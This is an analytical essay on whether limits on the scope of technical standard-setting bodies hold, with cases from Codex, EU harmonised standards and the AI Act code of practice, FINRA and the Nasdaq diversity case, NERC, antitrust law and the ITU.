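The rest of the dispute was about scope. In the official record of the 2011 session, reproduced by the University of Reading (2011), opponents argued that many countries do not allow drugs whose only purpose is growth, and that Codex should take consumers' concerns into account. Supporters answered that Codex had to decide on science "in view of the status of Codex standards" under the WTO agreement. So the exporters argued from the standards' legal force that the scope should stay narrow. When one session failed to adopt the limits, the USTR, the US government's trade office, blamed "non-science questions outside the mandate of Codex". *The Role of Science and “Other Factors” in Codex Decisions*, by Consumers International, the federation of consumer groups, takes the opposite view and treats such factors as an inescapable part of any food safety policy.

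In July 2012, Codex members voted 92 to 41 for a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to proceed, and 69 to 67 to adopt the ractopamine limits, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). The FAO (2012), one of Codex's two parent agencies, reported that seven members abstained. If one country had switched from yes to no, the final vote would have been tied. The EU said it would keep banning the drug at home and in imported meat, as eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) reports. Matsuo, Minato and Shiroyama (2015) concluded that the scientific disagreement was real but that other factors underlay it.

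A later dispute makes it easier to separate the two. In 2023 Codex considered limits for zilpaterol, a growth drug for cattle. The chair had consulted about 90 members and found no new concerns about the science, and the session reconfirmed that the risk assessment was a robust basis for setting limits. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) describes two attempts at compromise. Britain suggested a footnote stating that countries could decline to accept the limits, and the EU offered to let the draft advance to the last stage if it then stayed there. Neither proposal won consensus, and Codex adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49.

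Some of the 49 may have had doubts about cuts of meat that the assessment did not cover, as Thailand did. But many countries that accepted the assessment still voted against the standard. This kind of split is a problem for the case for a narrow mandate, because everyone had the same expert answer and they still disagreed about the standard.

The principles seem to invite opponents to record their reservations and let the standard through, but most declined to do so. Under the WTO agreement, a Codex standard counts in a trade dispute whether or not a country has accepted it, so abstaining protects a country less than it would if the standards were only advice. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) quotes China calling the vote the second "failure of Codex" it had witnessed.

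Members upheld the commitment to science in both votes, but gave up consensus to do so. The commitment also favoured exporters. If a standard may consider only whether residues are safe, an exporter with a favourable risk assessment should win, because an importer whose citizens dislike the practice has no valid argument against it. Exporters do not always win, though. Limits for rBST, a hormone that makes cows give more milk, had been awaiting final adoption since 1995. When members discussed them again in 2012, the United States said that the objections about animal welfare were outside Codex's mandate, but the members sent the limits back for another scientific review.

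### How the EU uses private standards

The EU gives private standards legal force on purpose. Since 1985 its legislators have tried to confine product laws to essential requirements and leave the detail to standards bodies. For example, under EU law, toys for children under three must not have loose parts small enough to swallow or inhale. A European standard specifies a small cylinder for testing this, and a part fails if it fits inside.

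A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to the European standards bodies, which may refuse it. If they accept, a technical committee writes a draft and the national standards bodies vote on it. Consultants check whether the text meets the law's requirements. The presumption of compliance applies only if the Commission then cites the standard in the Official Journal.

A toy maker may still prove that its toys are safe without using the cylinder, but few would bother. Legislators therefore have to trust the committee not to decide anything important when it writes the technical details, and the Commission has to notice if it does.

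Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made the Commission more responsible for that. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt, but the rock contained pyrite, and the floors heaved and cracked. The contract called for rock that met an Irish standard based on a European one, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret the European standard.

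The Court held in October 2016 that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and given it legal effect. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges in deciding whether the rock met the contract, because the presumption of compliance was meant to help goods move between countries, not to settle what a seller owes a buyer.

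In the other case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on a test for nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their documents. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal. It reasoned that because these standards are part of EU law, there is an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Court did not decide whether a standards body can hold copyright in them.

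Neither ruling addresses which questions a standards body may decide. But the Commission now knows that a court may interpret any standard it cites, so it has a reason to check drafts strictly, and industry groups have complained that it does. The standards bodies have also lost some control over a source of income. In October 2026 the Commission proposed legislating rules on access to the standards and creating registers of them, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026).

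### What the Commission asked of JTC 21

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The request covered ten areas: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the procedures for checking compliance. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Hennessy and Mügge report that the committee involves more than 1,000 experts and that by November 2025 it had published or begun 40 documents, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards.

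Most of the ten headings sound technical, but the standard on risk management must cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. ISO's general guidance defines risk by its effect on objectives, which in practice are usually an organisation's own. A bank whose software wrongly refuses mortgages to immigrants could still be meeting its objectives. The Commission's Joint Research Centre warned in 2024 that standards for the AI Act had to address risks to people, so JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing ISO and IEC standards.

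Bias raises the same difficulty in the standards on data. JTC 21 had to decide how much bias is acceptable because legislators had left that question open and the Commission passed it on in its request.

Once the standards bodies accept a request, the Commission cannot formally interfere with what they write. For AI, it tried to shape the process in advance by including strong wording in the request about inclusiveness and expertise in fundamental rights. Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that the Commission officials who joined its discussions had weighed in when drafts departed from the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this account cautiously because the meetings are confidential and few people would talk.

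The EU had already amended its standardisation law in 2022 so that only national standards bodies may take the decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies that represent everyone else, especially at ETSI, the telecommunications standards body. This mattered less when standards were purely voluntary, because a company with too many votes was then mainly a problem for its competitors.

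The labour, consumer and other groups that EU law brings into European committees have no equivalent right to take part at ISO and IEC, whose committees have turned some of them away. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, has written or is writing about 20 documents that overlap with JTC 21's programme. If JTC 21 adopts one of these, a trade union may find that the important arguments took place in a committee it could not join.

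The division of labour between politics and technical detail has therefore weakened in two ways, though no one amended the rules to permit either. A private committee is working on political questions because legislators left them open, and public officials are taking part in discussions that were supposed to be private.

### Late standards and the Commission's fallback

JTC 21 was supposed to finish by April 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that it missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and to skip the usual final vote for standards that did well in the public enquiry. This put some strain on consensus, because an expert who had spent two years arguing about a clause might now see a smaller group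 finish it.

The Commission had a stronger remedy. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets it write its own "common specifications", and following these gives the same presumption of compliance. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, ignore the terms of the request, or produce standards that don't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable time.

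The fundamental rights ground is unusual because it lets the Commission take work back from a committee that has delivered on time. It is a better safeguard than a clause limiting the committee to technical matters, because someone outside the committee can act on it. But the Commission would then need the expertise it went to the standards bodies to get, and companies might accuse it of imposing what they had failed to agree on.

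In November 2025, the Commission instead proposed to delay the law's high-risk rules until six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were available, subject to final dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Parliament and the member states rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates. The rules for standalone high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

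If the law had waited for the standards, even for a limited time, anyone who could slow down JTC 21 could also have postponed the obligations. A company that disliked the rules would have had a reason to keep raising objections. The fixed date makes delay riskier for companies, because they may have to comply without a standard to follow.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first result came in October 2026, when the Commission cited EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems. Providers of high-risk systems who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act. This was perhaps the easiest place to start, because Article 17 is about how a company organises itself, including its procedures for testing, documentation and handling complaints. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a provider could set these up perfectly and still have to choose its own thresholds.

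The other standards were still in development that month. In November 2026, after civil society groups had complained of secrecy and the influence of large technology companies, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to do more to make the standards bodies open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can embarrass the Commission but cannot order it to act, and has no authority over CEN or CENELEC.

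The Commission also wants alternatives to the official standards bodies. Its October 2026 proposal would allow wider use of technical specifications from elsewhere, let companies use some unfinished results to show that they comply, and bring in other standards organisations for urgent or very specialised work. If Parliament and the member states agree, JTC 21's successors could lose work by being slow, and that work could go to a consortium in which fewer outsiders take part.

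### A code instead of a standard

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It relies instead on the code of practice. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for such codes, mainly to cover the period before standards exist.

The Commission's AI Office ran the drafting, which began in September 2024. Thirteen independent academics and other experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 people signed up to take part, including developers, researchers, rightsholders and campaigners, and developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs published three drafts for comment before the final version of 10 July 2025. Participants could object, but they had no vote and the chairs did not need a consensus, so the process was more consultation than shared decision-making.

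The hardest argument about scope concerned systemic risks, which the developers of the most capable models must assess. The Act defines these broadly to include serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that come from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The drafters had to turn this definition into a list.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | What happened to discrimination |
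| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the compulsory list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Moved to a list of risks that companies could consider |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | Not named as compulsory, but companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks |

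Automated AI research remained, but as one of the capabilities that companies consider as a possible source of other risks. The provisions on discrimination were weakened more. In March 2025, several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were making optional what the legislature had meant to be compulsory. Part of their complaint still applies to the final text, because a company that considers fundamental rights and finds no systemic risk there has met its commitment.

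The chairs could defend the shorter list on technical grounds. Researchers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, while discrimination usually depends on how the model is used, and the Act covers many of those uses separately. But the change also relieved developers of a duty they did not want. It brought the list closer to the dangers that Bayer and Amodei would put in a narrow mandate, although manipulation stayed on it.

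### Did the code go beyond the Act?

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His short statement did not list the measures, but the code is easy to compare with the Act.

| Subject | AI Act | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | Send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
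| Testing for systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Copyright | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Also take steps against infringing outputs and give rightsholders a way to complain |
| Management | No specific rule on who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk | Allocate responsibilities and resources, and promote a healthy attitude to risk |

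Meta is right that the code contains commitments that the Act does not spell out. Where the Act requires reporting "without undue delay", the code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But a code is meant to supply such detail. Under Article 56, codes should cover "at least" the duties in the Act, expressly including the procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks. Reporting deadlines and outside evaluators fit within that scope.

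The objection is stronger on copyright. The Act requires a policy on complying with copyright law, and a promise to limit what the model produces goes further, though a sensible policy might well include one. xAI seems to have made a similar distinction, since it signed only the chapter on safety and security. On discrimination, by contrast, the code commits signatories to less than a reader of the Act might expect, because the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias among the possible systemic risks. "Far beyond" is therefore too strong for the code as a whole. The limit in Article 56 held for most of the safety chapter, but the copyright measures stretched it.

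Meta must still comply with the Act, even though it refused to sign the code. A developer that does not sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying, and the Commission has said that such companies may receive more requests for information. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine them. A fined company could test Meta's objection by asking the EU courts whether the Commission had punished it for breaking the law or only for ignoring the code.

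The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but that only harmonised standards carry the presumption of compliance. A signatory to the code has a good argument that it obeys the Act, but the Commission could still disagree.

People have nevertheless begun to read the code as if it were legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published in October, examines one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the commitment as a court would interpret a statute, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the provision's purpose. It also draws on general principles of EU law, then gives companies a detailed checklist for dividing the work into oversight,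 ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Act mentions none of these four roles for general-purpose models, and no legislature voted on the code or the checklist.

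## Do limits hold better when a regulator or court enforces them?

Meta complained that the EU's code went beyond the AI Act, but it did not have to prove this to a judge. In the United States, companies have taken similar complaints about private rule-makers to court, because Congress wrote the limits on some of them into statutes. The securities industry statute limits rules by their purpose, while the electricity grid statute prohibits the rule-maker from doing specific things.

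### FINRA and the purposes of the Act

Some people want to copy FINRA, the brokers' regulator, for AI. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a broker that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business.

FINRA's limit is in the Securities Exchange Act. The U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations* says FINRA's rules should aim, among other things, to prevent fraud, to promote fair trading and, "in general, to protect investors and the public interest". The rules may not fix commissions or minimum profits. They also may not use authority under the Act to regulate "matters not related to the purposes of this chapter [the Exchange Act]", apart from FINRA's own administration.

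Almost anything might serve the public interest, so the limit depends on how strictly someone reads the Act's purposes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, makes that judgment first. It publishes most proposed rule changes for comment, approves those it finds consistent with the Act and must reject the rest. But under the U.S. Code (2010), new fees, purely administrative changes and new interpretations of existing rules can take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can suspend such a change afterwards, but FINRA can still change its scope somewhat by reinterpreting a rule before anyone approves the new interpretation.

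Anyone whom an SEC approval harms can ask a federal appeals court to overturn it. The courts therefore read the Act's purposes last.

### Nasdaq's rules on board diversity

The clearest test of this wording involved Nasdaq, a stock exchange with more than 3,300 listed companies. Exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations, and their statute has almost the same clause as FINRA's. The original 1934 Act let exchanges regulate anything "not inconsistent with" the Act. Congress narrowed this power in 1975 to matters related to the Act's purposes, after the New York Stock Exchange had used its dominance to make its members charge fixed commissions.

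In 2020 Nasdaq asked the SEC to approve rules that it linked to "the social justice movement". Listed companies would publish figures on their directors' gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity, based on what the directors chose to report. Most companies would also need at least two directors who met Nasdaq's definition of diverse, or have to explain why they didn't. Nasdaq would check that a company had given an explanation but wouldn't judge its quality, so a company could comply by writing that it didn't think investors would find the information useful.

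The SEC approved the rules in 2021, with two commissioners dissenting. One of them, Hester Peirce, objected that Nasdaq and the SEC were using their "leverage over market participants" to address a social problem outside the Act's scope. Critics made the same complaint about trademark owners and the domain name system.

The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment, whose members included a Nasdaq-listed company, asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, to review the approval. Three judges unanimously upheld it in October 2023. The full court then reheard the case and overturned the approval by nine votes to eight in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2024).

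The SEC had justified the rules by saying investors wanted the information. It found the evidence mixed for Nasdaq's claim that diverse boards govern companies better, so it did not rely on that claim. Judge Andrew Oldham, writing for the majority, held that investor demand was not enough. In his reading, the Act exists mainly to protect people from fraud, manipulation and speculation, and to make exchanges compete. An exchange may require disclosure that has some connection with those aims. If it could require whatever investors asked for, he wrote, it could make directors reveal their religion, how they voted or whether they recycle.

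Oldham also examined the broad phrases the SEC had relied on. "Just and equitable principles of trade" concerns ethics in the securities business, and he saw nothing unethical in a company declining to describe its directors. The phrase about a free and open market concerns how people buy and sell securities. He read "the public interest" in light of the more specific aims that precede it in the sentence, so an exchange could not, for example, use it to protect people from tobacco. He accepted Nasdaq's existing rule that most directors must be independent because it could plausibly prevent fraud.

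The majority also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. It rejected the argument that the rules only required disclosure, calling the duty to explain a "public-shaming penalty".

Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the eight dissenters, replied that the Supreme Court had repeatedly called full disclosure a fundamental purpose of the Act. He said nobody had rebutted the evidence that many kinds of investors wanted the information, or that small investors found it harder to get than large ones. The Act says that the SEC "shall" approve a rule consistent with it. In Higginson's view, neither the SEC nor the court should ask whether investors ought to want the information. He argued that if Nasdaq had misjudged what investors wanted, companies could list their shares on a competing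 exchange.

That last point, that companies are free to leave, is stronger here than it would be for ICANN, because a company can move to the New York Stock Exchange. But moving costs money, and few companies would do it to avoid writing a short explanation. The majority is more convincing about the clause's purpose. If demand from investors is enough to connect a rule with the Act, the words Congress added in 1975 exclude very little. The major questions argument is weaker, since the rules came from a private exchange and, as Higginson noted, the challengers had dropped the argument.

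The limit held only because a court overruled the regulator that was supposed to enforce it, more than three years after the approval. The SEC had also approved a smaller exchange's rule requiring companies to publish a diversity policy. The majority called that approval another violation of the Act, but only in passing, because nobody had challenged it in court. The majority did not rule on a third Nasdaq rule, which offered companies free help finding diverse directors, because Nasdaq's authority to offer the help had expired in December 2023.

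The result also depended on which judges heard the case. Cooley (2024), a law firm, points out that Democratic presidents had appointed all three judges on the first panel, while Republican presidents had appointed 12 of the full court's 16 active judges. Party does not explain every vote, since two Republican appointees joined the dissent, but one more joining them would have reversed the outcome. Nasdaq did not take the case further, according to BCLP's *Nasdaq concedes invalidation of board diversity rule by divided fifth circuit* (2024). Courts elsewhere in the country can still read the clause differently.

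### Alpine's challenge to FINRA

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, argues that FINRA should not have its powers at all. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to 2019, when FINRA accused the firm of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a FINRA panel barred Alpine from the industry and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued FINRA that October. FINRA then began a faster procedure to expel the firm, saying that Alpine had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times.

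Alpine's two main arguments start from opposite assumptions. If FINRA is part of the government, its leaders must be appointed as the Constitution requires for government officers. If it is private, Congress has given it too much government power. Froomkin raised much the same dilemma with the Department of Commerce over ICANN.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave Alpine a partial victory. It held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but it left the larger questions undecided. FINRA changed its rules to provide for that review. The government opposed a Supreme Court hearing, and the Court declined to take the case in June 2025. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the government did not defend FINRA's structure and argued only that it was too early for the Court to hear the case.

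On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the suit. She rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims and held that the eighth, about the right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court. She found that FINRA is private and that its powers are lawful because the SEC can change any of its rules and review its penalties. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes one of Alpine's lawyers promising another appeal. It also quotes Dochtor Kennedy, who represents brokers in similar cases and calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on the record FINRA compiled.

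The wider question remains open. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a broker whom FINRA had fined asked the Supreme Court to hear another challenge.

Alpine's case is about who supervises FINRA, not which subjects its rules may cover. It still matters for scope limits because Howell upheld FINRA's powers on the ground that a government agency controls their use. If Congress let a private AI body keep models off the market, it would probably have to have an agency supervise that body. The agency would then decide first whether a new rule was within the body's mandate, as the SEC did for Nasdaq.

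### An express ban for the electricity grid

For the electricity grid, Congress ruled out specific powers. After the blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made standards for the high-voltage grid compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Grid companies that ignore them can face fines.

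Under the U.S. Code, a reliability standard may cover how companies run existing equipment and how they design additions they already plan. It may not include "any requirement to enlarge such facilities" or to build new power lines or power stations. A separate clause denies NERC and FERC the power "to set and enforce compliance with standards for adequacy or safety". Adequacy here means having enough electricity to meet demand, and the statute preserves the states' authority over it.

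A limit by purpose would not have prevented a rule requiring utilities to build power stations, because extra stations help keep the lights on and the rule would therefore be related to reliability. Congress excluded such rules anyway, because the decision to build also determines what customers pay and what goes up near their homes. The ban also binds FERC, which can order NERC to write a standard on a particular matter but can't order one that makes a utility build a power station. The SEC could approve Nasdaq's rules by reading the Exchange Act's purposes generously, but FERC has much less room to do that.

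The same statute requires NERC to assess periodically whether the grid has adequate supplies. NERC may therefore measure a shortage but not require anyone to end it. A regional standard that FERC approved in 2011 comes close to this limit. It requires grid planners in parts of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic to calculate how much spare capacity would limit shortages to about one day in ten years, but it doesn't require anyone to acquire that capacity.

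Politicians have pressed to give NERC's measurements more weight. The power industry publication RTO Insider reports that Jim Robb, then NERC's chief executive, told members about a bill in Congress that would require FERC to use NERC's long-term assessment when considering how to deal with shortages. Robb also thought President Trump's energy orders might give NERC more reason to speed up its plans to improve the assessments. NERC would still only measure under such a bill, but its forecast could prompt federal action, so utilities, states and power station owners would have more reason to fight over how NERC calculates it.

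The federal government has also acted without NERC. In August 2025 the Energy Department declared an emergency in part of the grid that serves the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, citing a shortage of generation and "resource adequacy concerns". It used its own emergency power to keep the Eddystone power station, near Philadelphia, available after its planned retirement. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) and officials and consumer advocates from three other states asked the department to reconsider.

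NERC's limit has held so far, and the department has taken over part of the work that NERC may not do. The explicit wording probably helped, and so did the states, which already had authority over adequacy and good reason to defend it. A new AI body might have no such rival to keep it within its limits. The grid case is also a poor guide to banning a body from "policy", because building a power station is a definite act that both sides can recognise. A ban on issuing licences or setting release dates for models would be closer to NERC's limit.

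### Competition law as a limit

Competition law can restrain a standards body even if its charter sets no limits on scope. In the 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the market leader sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the committee's chairman arranged for the society to issue a letter suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and the market leader's sales staff showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. Under US antitrust law, a successful claimant can usually recover three times its losses, so a single letter like this can threaten a standards body's finances.

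The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced but did not eliminate this risk. A court must weigh how a standards body's work affects competition before finding that work illegal. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission about the work in time, a claimant can recover only its actual losses. To qualify, a body must write voluntary consensus standards through procedures that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A committee controlled by a few large developers would probably not qualify.

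The protection covers writing and revising standards, and using them to check products. It excludes three kinds of conduct:

- exchanging information on matters such as costs, prices, sales or distribution, beyond what the standard reasonably requires
- dividing up a market between competitors
- agreeing to set or restrain prices

The Act also does not change the liability of companies that take part and stand to benefit. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring paid for about 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's meeting and vote against approving plastic pipe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a plastic-pipe maker could sue one of the steel-pipe makers.

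Suppose six AI developers sit on a committee that publishes a way to measure how much a model helps with cyberattacks. Each developer can still release its model whenever it likes, and customers can compare the results. The committee faces fairly little legal risk as long as it doesn't rig the test against a rival. Now suppose the six agree not to release a stronger model before June. A developer that was ready in January has to wait, and customers lose five months of competition. The 2004 Act does not mention release dates, but this agreement looks more like a limit on output than a standard, and courts often condemn such agreements without a long inquiry.

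The developers could say the delay was for safety, but this might not help them. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public and said such arguments belonged in Congress. Developers could still try to show that a short pause made the market work better, for example by letting customers trust the products. Some in the industry have asked for an antitrust waiver instead of relying on such a defence.

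A pass mark falls somewhere between a test method and a release date. If meeting it requires a trial with thousands of people, only the largest companies may be able to afford one. A smaller rival could then argue that those companies had used safety to shut it out.

European law draws a similar distinction. Huijts, a competition lawyer, considered Amodei's proposal that leading companies coordinate safety standards and limits on development. He thinks they could discuss common safety standards if they structured the talks carefully and did not keep competitors from entering or growing, but that coordination meant to limit output or protect established companies would be harder to defend. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) reviews fourteen forms of cooperation on AI and suggests ways to reduce the conflict with EU competition law, on the assumption that companies can redesign much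 of this work to make it lawful.

Competition law gives rivals a strong financial motive to object, which few other scope limits do. But it protects only competition, so a court might find no violation if a standards body began telling developers what their models may output about religion and every developer could comply at little cost.

A regulator's supervision can also weaken the limits set by antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. Congress itself banned fixed commissions that year. An AI standards body supervised by an agency might claim the same immunity unless its statute said that antitrust law still applied.

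## Can governments redraw a technical body's mandate?

A judge can hold a body to its mandate, but whoever wrote the mandate can usually rewrite it, leaving objectors with no breach to complain about. Rewriting it is harder when more people have to agree. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, governments that want a wider mandate have to win over others that don't. At NIST, the US standards agency, one administration changed the work on AI three times in twelve months. Companies and civil society can advise both bodies, but governments decide, so neither is multistakeholder.

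### The 2012 conference in Dubai

The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and writes standards for communications networks. It also administers a treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, which sets general principles for carrying calls and data between countries. Governments had last revised the treaty in 1988, before most people had heard of the internet, and they met in Dubai in December 2012 to update it.

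Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's secretary-general, had promised that the conference would work by consensus and would not be about the internet. Russia still proposed an article that would have given member states equal rights to manage the internet, including the assignment of names and numbers, which ICANN coordinates. A version co-sponsored by China, Saudi Arabia and several others leaked during the conference, and the sponsors withdrew it within days. European telephone companies had separately suggested that whoever sends traffic should pay the network that delivers it. Under that rule, a video site would pay a carrier each time one of the carrier's customers played a video.

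The final treaty has no article on the internet, and its opening article excludes "the content-related aspects of telecommunications". But it has new articles on network security and spam, and opponents doubted that a government could fight spam without looking at the content of messages. The conference also adopted a non-binding resolution that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance. The chair had asked delegations late one night to raise their nameplates to gauge opinion, and then treated the resolution as adopted.

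The promised consensus broke down over the preamble. African states wanted it to mention a right of states to access telecommunication services. Iran called for a vote, and the proposal passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then announced that it would not sign. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai. The 55 that did not sign there included the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, India and most of Europe.

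A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the 55 states that refused the new one stayed under the 1988 text. The majority could win votes at the conference, but it could not extend the ITU's authority to the countries where most of the largest internet companies were based. The limit on that authority still held for the states that refused, although the signatories had changed it slightly for themselves.

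### How AI entered the ITU's work

Governments can also widen the ITU's work without a treaty. Article 1 of the ITU's constitution states its purposes, but the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains that since 1998 the ITU has moved into information and communication technology in general and done more studies of the internet. Members direct such work through resolutions, which they pass at a plenipotentiary conference every four years. Members use these resolutions to assign work to the staff and committees without changing the constitution.

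The ITU was working on AI before it had an AI resolution. From 2018 to 2023, it and the World Health Organization ran a group on testing AI systems that diagnose disease, a subject that has little to do with telecommunications. Members could not agree on an AI resolution at their 2018 conference, but in Bucharest in 2022 they adopted Resolution 214, on AI and "telecommunications/information and communication technologies". In New Delhi in 2024, the assembly that directs the ITU's standards work adopted Resolution 101, on standards for AI "in support of" the same technologies.

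Both titles tie AI to communications. They easily cover a standard for software that predicts phone mast failures. They cover a chatbot safety test less clearly, but chatbots reach users over a network, and "information and communication technologies" can include almost anything digital. A delegate would have very little wording to cite in arguing that such a test was out of scope.

ITU staff describe the agency's AI work broadly. The secretary-general's 2026 *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* has a heading for "Standards and Policy" and notes a request for more money for AI. This roughly matches the growth from within that Barnett and Finnemore described, although the ITU's members had asked for the report and could have refused the money.

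Some of the demand comes from poorer countries that want practical help. Egypt proposed an AI resolution that directs the ITU's development sector to provide technical assistance and training. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that several regional groups and individual countries had concerns, which Egypt addressed before the text won consensus. American business was not hostile to every such text. USCIB, a US business group, was pleased with many of the outcomes in Bucharest and counted the AI resolution among those its members followed most closely.

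### What governments agreed in Doha

Governments had another chance to redraw the mandate at the plenipotentiary conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The old dispute over the telecommunications treaty returned. An ITU expert group had spent three years reviewing the treaty. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) reports that Belarus, Tajikistan and the Russian companies MegaFon and Rostelecom were among those that suggested revisions at the group's last meeting, in January. RCC, a regional group of post-Soviet communications administrations, also submitted suggestions.

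A group of African countries filed another proposal on 7 November, two days before the conference opened. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* explains that it would amend Resolution 146, which sets out how the ITU reviews the treaty. The amendment could lead to a conference that changes how the internet is run, though it would not change this itself. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that other proposals called instead for an end to the reviews. Governments also submitted proposals on internet identifiers, domain name system security and the fees networks charge one another.

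The ITU announced a consensus at the end of the conference. Of its 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of what the conference decided. The other 21 were not necessarily protesting, since a delegation may leave early or lack the authority to sign. The announcement omits how members settled the disputes over the treaty and the internet, and who opposed which text. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the last day, but only for authorised users. Anyone without access therefore has to rely on a summary to judge whether the ITU's role has grown.

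IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) summarizes members' position on AI as support for "international AI standards and best practices for more efficient, resilient" communications technologies. If the words after "for" limit the whole phrase, the ITU may write only AI standards that improve networks, much as in Resolution 101. If they limit only "best practices", the standards could include one for testing frontier models. The narrow reading seems more natural, but a government that wants the broad one could probably use the same wording to defend it.

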